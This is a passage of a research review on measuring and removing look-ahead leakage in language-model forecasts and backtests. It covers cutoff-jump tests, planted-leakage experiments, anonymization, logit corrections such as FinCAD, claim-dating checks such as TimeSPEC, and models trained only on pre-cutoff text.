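The clean model doesn't have to be as good as the audited one, because a constant difference in ability cancels out. But its performance must change between the two periods by the same amount as the audited model's would without leakage. This condition is hard to satisfy because the clean model's training data ends earlier, so the same question is further from its cutoff.

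A weak clean model may know too little for its forecasts to benefit from recent background. Its scores then barely change, and the method counts the audited model's benefit from that background as leakage. If the clean model's scores fall too steeply, the method misses leakage instead. Zhang and Stadie recommend using an older version of the audited model, or a similar model from the same period, as the clean model, and checking that the two models' scores move in parallel on questions that neither can have seen.

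### What rewording can and can't reveal

Zhang and Stadie also consider a test that needs neither a known cutoff nor a second model. A researcher asks the same question in several wordings, averages the forecasts, and checks whether the average is related to the remaining error, *y* − *p*. The two are unrelated for a well-calibrated forecaster, because events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so the errors cancel out at every level of confidence.

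A partial memory raises the forecast for events that happen, but not by enough, so forecast and error rise and fall together. Under the mixture formula, the strength of this relationship is proportional to *w*(1 − *w*).

This expression shows why the test can only detect leakage, not measure how much there is. It equals 0.16 at both *w* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.8, although the model gets 36% of the possible gain in the first case and 96% in the second. With full recall it is zero, the same as with no leakage.

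The test also works poorly on overconfident models, because their overly extreme forecasts produce a relationship in the opposite direction. Researchers first have to correct the overconfidence, using questions the model can't have seen. Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5 with eight wordings of each question. They found a significant sign of leakage with one standard correction but not with another. They had decided in advance that the result had to hold under both, so they treat it only as suggestive.

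### Planting leakage on purpose

To test their methods on a known case of leakage, Zhang and Stadie made two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and trained both further on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. The documents gave both copies the same background, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes.

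The experiment used 988 questions that the original model didn't already answer confidently and correctly. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents in the training text. The inflation is the Brier score of the model trained without the outcomes minus that of the model trained with them. It was −0.003 with no copies, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. A single copy therefore had a small effect, and the result with no copies shows that training on outcomes didn't noticeably improve forecasts on other questions from the same period.

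Zhang and Stadie also tested the formula. They estimated *w* from how far the forecasts had moved towards the outcomes, which gave 0.42 for 64 documents. They sorted the questions into five groups by the Brier score of the copy without access to the outcomes. With 64 documents, the inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. Across the tests with 16 and 64 documents, the formula's prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. It was too high for the hardest questions, where memory shifted the forecast less.

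Sorting questions by a model's actual errors may exaggerate this pattern, because some large errors are bad luck. When Zhang and Stadie sorted instead by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the inflation with 64 documents was 0.068 for the most certain third of the questions, 0.068 for the middle third and 0.053 for the least certain third. The formula had predicted 0.127 for the least certain third. It therefore seems useful for understanding why partial memory matters, but unreliable for correcting individual scores.

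At the April boundary, the jump was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The method found the planted leakage, but the jump was about twice the actual average inflation of 0.024. One likely reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy that saw them became more likely to answer "no" to all questions, including later ones, where "yes" was more common. This made its later scores worse, which widened the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore interpret a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, which can be larger or smaller than the inflation of the earlier scores.

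The usual check also worked here, giving 0.053 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.001 for the copy without them. The experiment shows that the jump responds to real leakage. It doesn't show that the method works better than the usual check when recency is strong, as it seems to have been in the five leading models.

The number of documents is a poor guide to commercial models, which learn from far more text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted items from standard tests up to 256 times, chose at random which items to repeat, and trained otherwise identical models without them. Zhang and Stadie used the published results for the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, and found that one copy of a test item raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

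Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect when there was more other text in the training data. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end. A minor event covered in a single news report may therefore leave almost no trace in a commercial model, unlike an election covered in thousands.

Those reports all use different words. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on reworded test questions couldn't answer the originals, but models trained on reworded biographies could supply the personal details even when asked in a new way. News about an outcome is probably more like the biographies, since many writers repeat one simple fact.

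### What the tests found in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie used both methods on models that companies had already released. They looked for jumps at the stated cutoffs of four models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. They also compared five models with GPT-5. They chose GPT-5 as the clean model before looking at any results, because its scores on later questions were most like those of Qwen3.5, their main target. The last column gives the smallest effect that each test would have detected 80% of the time.

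| Method | Model | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Jump at the cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Clean model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Clean model | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| Clean model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
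| Clean model | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| Clean model | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

No estimate is significantly above zero, but the tests could easily have missed leakage that matters. Planting 64 documents per question produced the largest planted effect, 0.063, and four of the nine tests couldn't reliably have detected an effect of that size. FutureSearch's frozen archive can separate systems whose scores differ by 0.004, less than a tenth of the smallest effect in the table.

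The comparisons with GPT-5 have further weaknesses. Zhang and Stadie divided the questions at July 2025, but Qwen3.5's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so it may have learned outcomes from both periods. The comparison would miss leakage that helped equally in both. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5's scores fell more steeply than theirs for reasons unrelated to leakage. The estimates also depend on which clean model is used. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055 but was still not significant.

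A different comparison did find a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the events happened, so they can't contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with those that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 1, 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

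The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. It ranged from 0.061 to 0.087 when Zhang and Stadie used longer or shorter periods around the cutoff, and was significant each time. But they also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where they should have found none. The jump for GPT-5.5 is larger than any of these, so leakage is the most plausible explanation, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain. In the planted experiment the jump was twice the true inflation, so adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's backtested Brier scores could overcorrect them.

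GPT-5.5's jump in the table is only 0.034, perhaps because MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have cutoffs in January 2026. They may have learned the same outcomes from before December, in which case subtracting their scores would remove some of the leakage.

### Dated programming problems

Zhang and Stadie checked that the method can find leakage in a released model by using LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labeled with their contest dates. Earlier research had found signs that models remembered some of these problems. The share that GPT-4o solved dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to newer models whose training data covered the whole period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at the five other dates that Zhang and Stadie tested.

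GPT-4o's result held up after accounting for problem difficulty, while Claude's became marginal. Zhang and colleagues report that the drop on LiveCodeBench disappears when a model rewrites the problems, which is consistent with models having remembered the originals.

The method worked less well on newer models. GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 had no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3's largest drops came two to three months before its stated cutoff. GPT-5 had a significant change of 11.9 points in the wrong direction. Zhang and Stadie explain that the comparison models had improved more on later problems than GPT-5 had, which breaks the assumption behind the method. The failure was obvious here because negative leakage makes no sense, but a similar mismatch in the other direction would have looked like real leakage.

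### Memory is easier to find than inflation

Economic forecasts have even less data. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave seven modern open models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter had been above 2%. For comparison, they put the same questions to small models trained only on text from before the outcomes. One of these, whose training text ended in 2011, ranked a strong quarter above a weak one 60% of the time for quarters from 2012 on, apparently from general expectations about dates and periods. Chance (50%) is therefore the wrong baseline for a memory test, since a model can beat it without having seen the outcomes.

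Six of the seven modern models clearly did better than the main comparison model, so they seemed to remember which years had strong growth. Arunkumar and colleagues then had the models read statements by the US Federal Reserve and used their readings to forecast growth over 50 quarters. Models that could know the outcomes gained a few percent in accuracy at most, and whether they gained at all depended on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021. The test could reliably detect only gains of 8.8% to 13.1%, so it could not measure how the models' memory affected the forecasts.

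### Which controls survive for simulated ignorance

The gap that Li and colleagues measured between simulated and true ignorance also separates earlier questions from later ones, so the questions' recency may explain some of it. Their comparison with human forecasters doesn't rule this out, because people keep reading the news. Human scores therefore can't show how much worse a model does as its knowledge goes out of date.

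The jumps at each model's own cutoff are still some evidence of leakage. Harder questions can't explain them, but recency might, because it also depends on each model's cutoff. The size of the jumps is better evidence than their timing. On questions it should not have been able to remember, GPT-5.5's scores differed by 0.061 between the two halves of a period of about seven months. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse by about 0.13 and 0.17 at their cutoffs, which is a lot for recency alone to explain. But these are quarterly averages for two models, without margins of error.

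The direct comparison between those two models holds up best, because GPT-5.1 can serve as the clean model. Its stated cutoff comes before both groups of questions. From the last quarter of 2024 to the later questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's score worsened by almost 0.09 more than GPT-5.1's. Recency depends on how far the questions are from each model's cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had at least three months of fresher news. Li and colleagues therefore can't rule recency out by pointing out that both models faced the same questions at the same distance from resolution. But fresher news should also have left DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly ahead on the later questions, and it was slightly behind. The difference is good evidence that something more than recency was involved, but it isn't a reliable measure of inflation. Nobody has checked that the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount without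 leakage, and DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is uncertain.

Even if recency explained the whole swing, simulated ignorance would still have failed, because a model that uses news from autumn 2024 is not answering as if it were the beginning of 2023.

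## Removing later knowledge when the model answers

A researcher who can estimate leakage may still want forecasts without it. Training a new model on older text is expensive, so several methods keep the existing model and intervene when it answers. They hide which company a text is about, adjust the model's output probabilities, or check the facts it gives as reasons.

### Taking out the names

Most work on hiding identities comes from finance, where a model reads a news story and judges whether it is good or bad for a company. If the model can't identify the company, it can't draw on what the shares did next. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced the company's name in each headline with a random string and left the rest unchanged. They compared trading on the original headlines with trading on the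 anonymized ones.

A company's name in a headline can affect the model's judgment in two ways. The model may remember what happened after the story, and this leakage improves backtest results. Its general impression of the company may also distort its reading of the headline, which Glasserman and Lin call distraction. Anonymized headlines did better within the training period, so distraction apparently hurt results more than leakage helped. Leakage may still have been present, because the comparison shows only the net effect.

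Removing the name achieves little if the rest of the text identifies the company. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more thorough method, *entity neutering*, alongside models trained only on older text. One language model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, and a second tries to name the company. These steps repeat until the second model fails. William Mullins, who presented the original study at the University of Chile, reports that ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance in more than 500,000 neutered financial news articles. When the company was not identified, the model's judgment of the neutered article matched its judgment of the original more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

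Lopez-Lira and colleagues, however, found that models can often reconstruct companies and dates in masked text from the surrounding context. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a reason to doubt the protection that masking gives. Benhenda cites a similar finding about companies by Sarkar and Vafa. Neutering may do better because it rewrites the whole text and tests the result. But Qian and colleagues found that a model can use knowledge it doesn't report, so its failure to name the company is weak evidence that it isn't using later knowledge. The period can also remain recognizable when the company isn't. For example, an article about factories closing in a pandemic points to 2020.

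### What disappears with the name

Wu and colleagues use the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs to show how masking can remove useful information. The layoffs probably signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may signal discipline at a very profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so the model can't distinguish them.

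To measure this loss without leakage, they used transcripts of companies' earnings calls from after the training cutoff. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated how likely S&P was to downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. Forecasts from the original transcripts were more accurate than forecasts from anonymized ones, whether a program had replaced the names and numbers with placeholders or a model had neutered the text. The anonymized forecasts added no significant predictive power to the original ones.

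They then masked the transcripts again, each time leaving one kind of detail in place. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, restored much more of the lost accuracy than keeping place names. But exact revenue figures and executives' names are also among the best clues to a company's identity. About 41% of the loss came from the model citing different evidence or losing a reason altogether, and the remaining 59% came from it reading the same passage differently without the context.

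This complicates the use of anonymization to measure leakage. Mullins and his co-authors treat the difference between results from original and neutered text as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues object that the difference also includes lost information. In terms of accuracy,

difference = leakage removed + sound information lost − distraction removed

If the only side effect of masking is lost information, the bound is too loose but still holds. The bound fails if the masked text still reveals the company, because the same leakage then affects both versions and cancels out. It can also fail if removing distraction helps the model more than losing information hurts it, as Glasserman and Lin's results suggest can happen.

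Wu and colleagues also looked for leakage in transcripts from the final year before the cutoff and found little sign of it. For that task, anonymization would have made the forecasts worse while fixing a problem that was small or absent. A researcher who looked only at older transcripts could have mistaken the drop in accuracy for evidence that anonymization had removed leakage.

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping names between documents instead of masking them. Swapping also distorts the text's meaning, and a swapped-in name could trigger memorized information about the wrong company.

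None of these methods suits most forecasting questions. An earnings call contains evidence that a model can judge without knowing the speaker. But masking the name and year in "Will any new country join NATO in 2023?" leaves a question about an unnamed alliance in an unnamed year, which nobody could answer.

### Correcting a large model with two small ones

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Anyone with access to the logits can adjust them before the model picks a word, without changing the model's weights.

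Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, do this with two small models. They train one further on text the large model should forget, such as news from after 2010, and the other on text it should keep, such as news from before 2010. For each possible next word,

corrected logit = large model's logit + *α* × (keep model's logit − forget model's logit)

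The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. A word's score stays the same if both small models give it the same probability, and the word becomes less likely if only the forget model gives it a high probability.

Suppose the answer to a question is either "yes" or "no". The large model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the forget model 80% and the keep model 50%. As odds, these are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. The correction multiplies the large model's odds by (1/4)^*α*. With *α* = 1 the odds become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. With *α* = 2 they become 0.56 to 1, or 36%. The more likely answer therefore depends on *α*, and the formula doesn't determine which value would reproduce an ignorant model's forecast.

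Merchant and Levy tested the method on Google's Gemma 3, using two copies of the 4-billion-parameter version to correct the 27-billion-parameter version. From 294 large US mergers, they kept 41 that the large model usually remembered and the small one usually didn't. They split these into two sets, used one as the text to forget and the other as the text to keep, and then swapped them. They told Gemma in the prompt that it was the end of the year before the merger and asked which companies the buyer was most likely to consider acquiring.

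The correction significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real targets of the mergers it was supposed to forget. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.9% to 77.6%. A harsher version, which forbids the 250 words on which the two small models differ most, lowered accuracy to 75.1%. Running the small models adds roughly 30% to the computation.

But rumors precede many mergers, so a good analyst would sometimes have guessed the right target, and naming it less often is not always better. The right comparison is a model as capable as Gemma that never read about the mergers, and no such model was available. The researchers also knew exactly which 41 facts to suppress. In a backtest on many subjects, the forget model would need text covering everything relevant that the large model had learned since the forecast date.

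Their other financial test is limited in a different way, because it removed an outdated impression rather than later knowledge. They asked Gemma to pick airline stocks, and trained the forget model on reports about Southwest and United from 2014 to 2016 and the keep model on reports from 2022 to 2024. Gemma's choices changed as intended.

The method is also sensitive to format. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." and a small model predicts a stock symbol, the difference between the small models' predictions may reflect format more than knowledge. Merchant and Levy warn that this can produce unstable answers.

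### Is this machine unlearning?

Merchant and Levy describe their method as a form of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Many unlearning methods change the model's weights, but theirs acts only when the model answers. On the news portion of MUSE, a standard unlearning benchmark, their method matched or beat earlier ones at removing the articles while preserving other abilities. Unlike the merger test, MUSE includes a model retrained without the articles, which shows how a model should behave after successful unlearning.

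A method that succeeds on MUSE won't necessarily work for backtesting. A benchmark can specify the articles to forget, whereas knowledge of an election or a financial crisis comes from a great many texts, often ones that mention the event only in passing. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) add in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that methods which change the weights need a carefully chosen set of things to forget and may damage related knowledge. The proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues also applies to unlearned models, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that unlearning removed knowledge of the outcome.

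### Subtracting what the model remembers

Li, Wang and Ma avoid training extra models. Their method, FinCAD, runs the same model with two prompts. One contains financial data about a stock on a given date and asks whether to buy, sell or hold. The other leaves out the data and tells the model to recall what it knows. For each possible next word,

corrected logit = (1 + *α*) × logit with the data − *α* × logit from memory

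The table shows the effect for a simplified choice between buying and not buying, with invented probabilities and *α* = 1.

| Probability of "buy" with the data | From memory alone | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 38% |
| 70% | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% |

In the first row, the correction works as Li, Wang and Ma intend, because the model favors buying more strongly from memory than with the full prompt. In the second, the model remembers nothing useful, yet the correction makes it more confident. In the third, the model's memory also favors buying, but the correction still raises the probability of buying. A fixed *α* would therefore distort many answers that contain no leakage.

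The subtraction may also leave the memory in place. Imagine that a logit is simply the sum of three parts, the evidence in the data (*E*), sound background knowledge (*B*) and the remembered outcome (*M*). If the memory prompt produces *B* + *M*, the corrected logit is

(1 + *α*)(*E* + *B* + *M*) − *α*(*B* + *M*) = (1 + *α*)*E* + *B* + *M*

Memory keeps its full weight, and only the evidence gains weight. To cancel *M* when *α* = 1, the memory prompt must make *M* twice as strong as it is under the ordinary prompt, without also doubling *B*.

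FinCAD therefore depends on a prompt that is good at eliciting memories. Li, Wang and Ma used a program that proposes different wordings and keeps the one that best helps the model recall whether share prices rose or fell between 2005 and 2015. For three of the five main models, the program kept the wording it had started with. For Starling-7B, it chose a prompt about a corporation buying its rival, which doesn't mention memory, so it is hard to know what that prompt elicits.

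### Memory or sound background?

To set *α*, FinCAD first has the model complete a sentence of the form "After this date, this company's stock went", and measures its confidence in "up" or "down". It compares this with the model's confidence about the same company on 12 other dates. Li, Wang and Ma reason that memories concern particular dates, while a general opinion such as "NVIDIA is a strong company" should give similar confidence on all of them. The formula is

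*α* = *α*ₘₐₓ × (variation in confidence between dates) × (extra confidence on this date)

Both factors are scaled for each model, the first can't exceed 1, and the result has an upper limit. If the model is no more confident than usual about the date, *α* is zero and its answer stays the same.

This rule can miss later knowledge, and it can also remove predictions based on information available at the time. NVIDIA's shares rose in most years of the 2010s, so a model that has memorized this may confidently answer "up" for almost any date. FinCAD would treat the answer as a lasting opinion of the company and leave it unchanged, although an investor in 2012 could not have known how well NVIDIA would do. A model may also be unusually confident that bank shares will fall in autumn 2008 because of news published before the forecast date. FinCAD may treat that confidence as memory of later events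 and subtract it.

Merchant and Levy's method instead uses the choice of training text to determine what to suppress. It suppresses whatever distinguishes the forget model from the keep model, which may include writing style and general background as well as outcomes.

### What the trading results show

Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD with trading simulations on five large companies from 2010 to 2020. The correction reduced average returns by 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Phi-4. When Qwen traded NVIDIA, $100,000 grew to $237,000 with the correction and $1,089,000 without it. As a correction aimed at memory should, it had little effect in 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Phi-4's results didn't change because *α* was zero every day, and Qwen's changed only slightly.

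But lower returns don't prove that the earlier ones came from memory. Even without the correction, Qwen earned less on all five stocks than someone who bought them at the start and held them. In a decade of rising prices, anything that made the model hold fewer shares would have reduced its returns. Llama-3.1-8B's returns rose by 27% on average with FinCAD, mostly because of Apple. Each simulation also ran only once, with randomly sampled answers.

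Comparing rankings is more informative. The researchers ranked 11 models by risk-adjusted return on an S&P 500 fund from 2010 to 2020, and again for 2025, when none of the models could have memorized the outcomes. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and averaged the result over every possible group of seven models.

| Method used for 2010–2020 | Agreement with the 2025 ranking |
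|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Anonymized names | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore the future | 0.48 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |

FinCAD improved the agreement from 0.78 to 0.85, while hiding the names made it worse. However, the prompts still included the date and the fund's recent prices, so the anonymization was weak. FinCAD's gain is modest evidence because it comes from 11 models and a single year of comparison, and Li, Wang and Ma present it as a description, not a statistical test.

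The effect on other abilities varied by model. At a fixed strength, average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose by 2.2 points for Phi-4 and fell by 4.3 for DeepSeek-7B, which lost 21 points on school mathematics problems. All the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. FinCAD needs the logits at every step, so it can't work on many closed models.

### Checking the claims behind a forecast

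In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie work only with text, so their method applies to any model. They have the model list dated facts, argue from them and give a probability. Then they find the earliest date on which the public could have known each fact, and count the fact as leaked if that date is after the forecast date.

Some claims need no search, such as definitions, which are always safe, and statements of the outcome, which are always leaked. For other claims, another model judges whether the stated date is plausible and searches the web if it isn't. One question, asked as of September 1, 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Qwen3.5-35B dated a settlement with the regulator to late August, but the search showed that the date was September 29.

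A leaked fact matters more if it changes the forecast. To measure this, the researchers have the model forecast from different subsets of its claims and calculate each claim's *Shapley value*, the average change it causes over all the orders in which someone could add the claims one by one. Suppose a model gives 50% with no claims, 60% with a legitimate claim, 80% with a leaked one and 90% with both. The legitimate claim adds 10 points whichever comes first, and the leaked one adds 30. The leakage score is the leaked claims' share of the total influence:

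leakage score = 30 / (10 + 30) = 75%

For the Musk question, the score was 46%, and the most influential claim was that Musk had paid a fine of $20 million.

The same researchers built TimeSPEC to prevent such leaks. The model searches the web with a date limit and drafts a forecast. A checker then removes claims that fail the date test. If any fail, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the checker also examines. The model then makes its final forecast using only the question and the verified claims.

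They compared TimeSPEC with simpler procedures on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs. Each cell gives the leakage score, then the Brier score.

| Procedure | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and claim check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Instruction and date-limited search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
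| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC was good at removing leaks that came from search results. On questions from after the cutoffs, which the model couldn't answer from memory, date-limited search still produced leakage scores of 17% to 19%. TimeSPEC reduced them to between 3% and 4%. A checker can usually flag information from a document only if the model states it, and the model often did so on these questions.

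The result was different when Qwen answered from memory, without search. The claim check removed more than two thirds of the measured leakage, but the Brier score worsened by only 0.006. The leaked knowledge that the model stated may have barely helped its predictions, or the model may have kept using that knowledge without stating it.

### Influences that never become claims

The leakage score can't distinguish between these explanations, because Shapley values divide only the difference between the forecast with all the claims and the forecast with none. If a model learned in training that an event happened, it may answer 95% before it is given any claims. If legitimate claims then raise the forecast to 97%, they are credited with the 2 points, and the leakage score is zero even though the 95% came from later knowledge. The prompts for these partial forecasts also don't mention the forecast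 date.

TimeSPEC has the same gap, because the model that makes the forecast in the final step still contains everything it learned in training. Instructing it to use only the listed evidence is another request for simulated ignorance. Zhang, Chen and Stadie argue that this step keeps out unchecked knowledge because the prompt contains only the question and verified claims, but they acknowledge that the method blocks leaked information without removing it from the model.

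A model can also use hindsight to choose which true, properly dated facts to cite. One task was to rank five healthcare stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019. Moderna came first because of its Covid-19 vaccine. When told only to respect the date, Qwen ranked all five correctly and explicitly mentioned the pandemic. When it checked its own claims without a search, two vaguely worded references to later events remained, including one to a "vaccine development catalyst". TimeSPEC removed every later claim and got a leakage score of zero, but Qwen still put Moderna first, now citing the company's recovery during 2019. An analyst at the time might have made the same argument, so the answer alone doesn't show whether Qwen based its ranking on the 2019 evidence or on knowledge of the later returns.

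Across 100 such rankings, the score fell from 0.704 with the instruction alone to 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where 0.5 means no relation to the real order. Zhang, Chen and Stadie interpret the drop as the removal of false skill. They are probably largely right, but the method doesn't show whether the remaining 0.113 above chance is skill or unstated memory.

The check can also discard legitimate facts. TimeSPEC was asked to predict basketball player Kevin Durant's next salary as of June 23, 2019, and it answered $29.5 million a year. The real contract, announced a week later, paid about $41 million. The researchers call this an honest error, but they also say the uncorrected answer included a legitimate fact, that the maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience was about $39.9 million. An analyst who knew that figure could have made a much closer prediction.

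As with the reasoning trace on the Russian ceasefire, a researcher could give the verified claims to a model that doesn't know the outcome and let that model set the probability.

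## Models trained only on text from before a date

Methods applied when a model answers can't change what it learned in training. Some researchers therefore build *point-in-time models*, which they train only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model has no later knowledge to suppress, provided that no later text slipped into its training data.

In finance, researchers train a new model for each year, so a backtest on 2018 can use a model whose training text ends in 2017. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) presents one such series, ChronoGPT, and Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce a similar one in *DATEDGPT*. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) explains that an older series, TiMaGPT, follows the same principle, and applies that principle to Polish text from before 1919.

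Other developers set the cutoff a century or more ago, to study the language of the past or to see what a model can work out without modern knowledge. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released the largest of these models in *Introducing talkie*. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War.

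| Model | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | Wikipedia versions and news, yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022 | About 0.1 billion |
| ChronoGPT | General text, yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 | At most 4 billion |
| DatedGPT | About 100 billion tokens of web pages per model, yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion |
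| talkie-1930 | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 | 13 billion |

The limit for ChronoGPT comes from Luo and colleagues, who report that the largest of the yearly financial models has 4 billion parameters.

### From dated text to a model that answers questions

Yan and colleagues date each web page by the day a crawler downloaded it. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain information from 2016. Similarly, a frozen archive can't contain information from after the date it was frozen.

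Old books have no such record, so builders have to rely on library catalogs. Scanned books also often contain text added later. Luo and colleagues removed additions such as ownership stamps ("Harvard College Library"), donors' notes, web addresses and publishers' details. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

Even the program that splits text into tokens can carry information about dates. In *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, Brini (2026) found that if a whole number could be a single token, 2008 and 2015 would each be one token, but 2019 and 2024 would each be two. A model could use this difference to tell roughly when a text was written, so Brini made every digit a separate token.

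Developers can build a yearly series by training each model from scratch or by continuing to train the previous year's model on the new year's text. DatedGPT trains each model from scratch on the same amount of text, which takes about 2,000 GPU-hours per model. Continuing from the previous year's model takes less computing, but later models then receive more training in total, which could make them better for reasons unrelated to later knowledge.

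Tuning the model to answer questions could reintroduce knowledge from after the cutoff date, because people today or modern models usually write the example answers. Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn pages from each year into questions and answers, but allowed only words from the source page and a fixed list of words such as "the" and "because". A program rejected every pair that broke this rule, which left about 60,000 pairs per year.

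Luo and colleagues apply the same restriction to TypewriterLM's answers. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. The researchers then trained the pre-1913 model itself to write questions and used it to produce another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

Hindsight can still affect the choice of material despite the word rule. Modern models picked DatedGPT's source pages and the questions about them. Such a model might take a page written in 2019 and pick the one sentence about a new virus. This resembles the problem with search rankings, though the effect is probably small compared with that of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training text.

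### How misdated text gets in

When Levine and colleagues asked talkie-1930 who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932. It also listed laws from his New Deal. They attribute this to imperfect filtering of the training text.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) describes a worse failure with a classical Chinese model that was meant to contain no knowledge from after 1840. The books had no publication dates, so Liu dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The collection therefore contained modern books, but very little from the two centuries before 1840. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, it began to write the name of the next reign.

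Liu then had a language model classify most of the books by title, category and opening lines, and wrote rules to delete paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishers or scholars. A search of the cleaned text for those names found almost nothing, but this only confirmed that the rules had run. Liu therefore searched for signs of later text that the rules didn't use, and found at least four books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

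A late year in the text doesn't reliably show that a document was written after the cutoff. Kocur's Polish collection includes a 1908 report on a loan to be repaid by 1968, and an encyclopedia in which scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989. Deleting every document that mentions a late year would remove authentic text. Catalog dates are also unreliable. Kocur checked about 4,000 documents from less reliable sources and found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none with a suspicious catalog date.

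Kocur estimates that, after cleaning, later text from one of the two sources makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection. If talkie's training text had the lower rate, it would contain about 100 million tokens of later text, or roughly a thousand books. This would matter little for most questions, but a single book could supply the answer to a particular question.

### Testing for a cutoff by surprise

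Builders also test the finished model by measuring how much a description of an event surprises it:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

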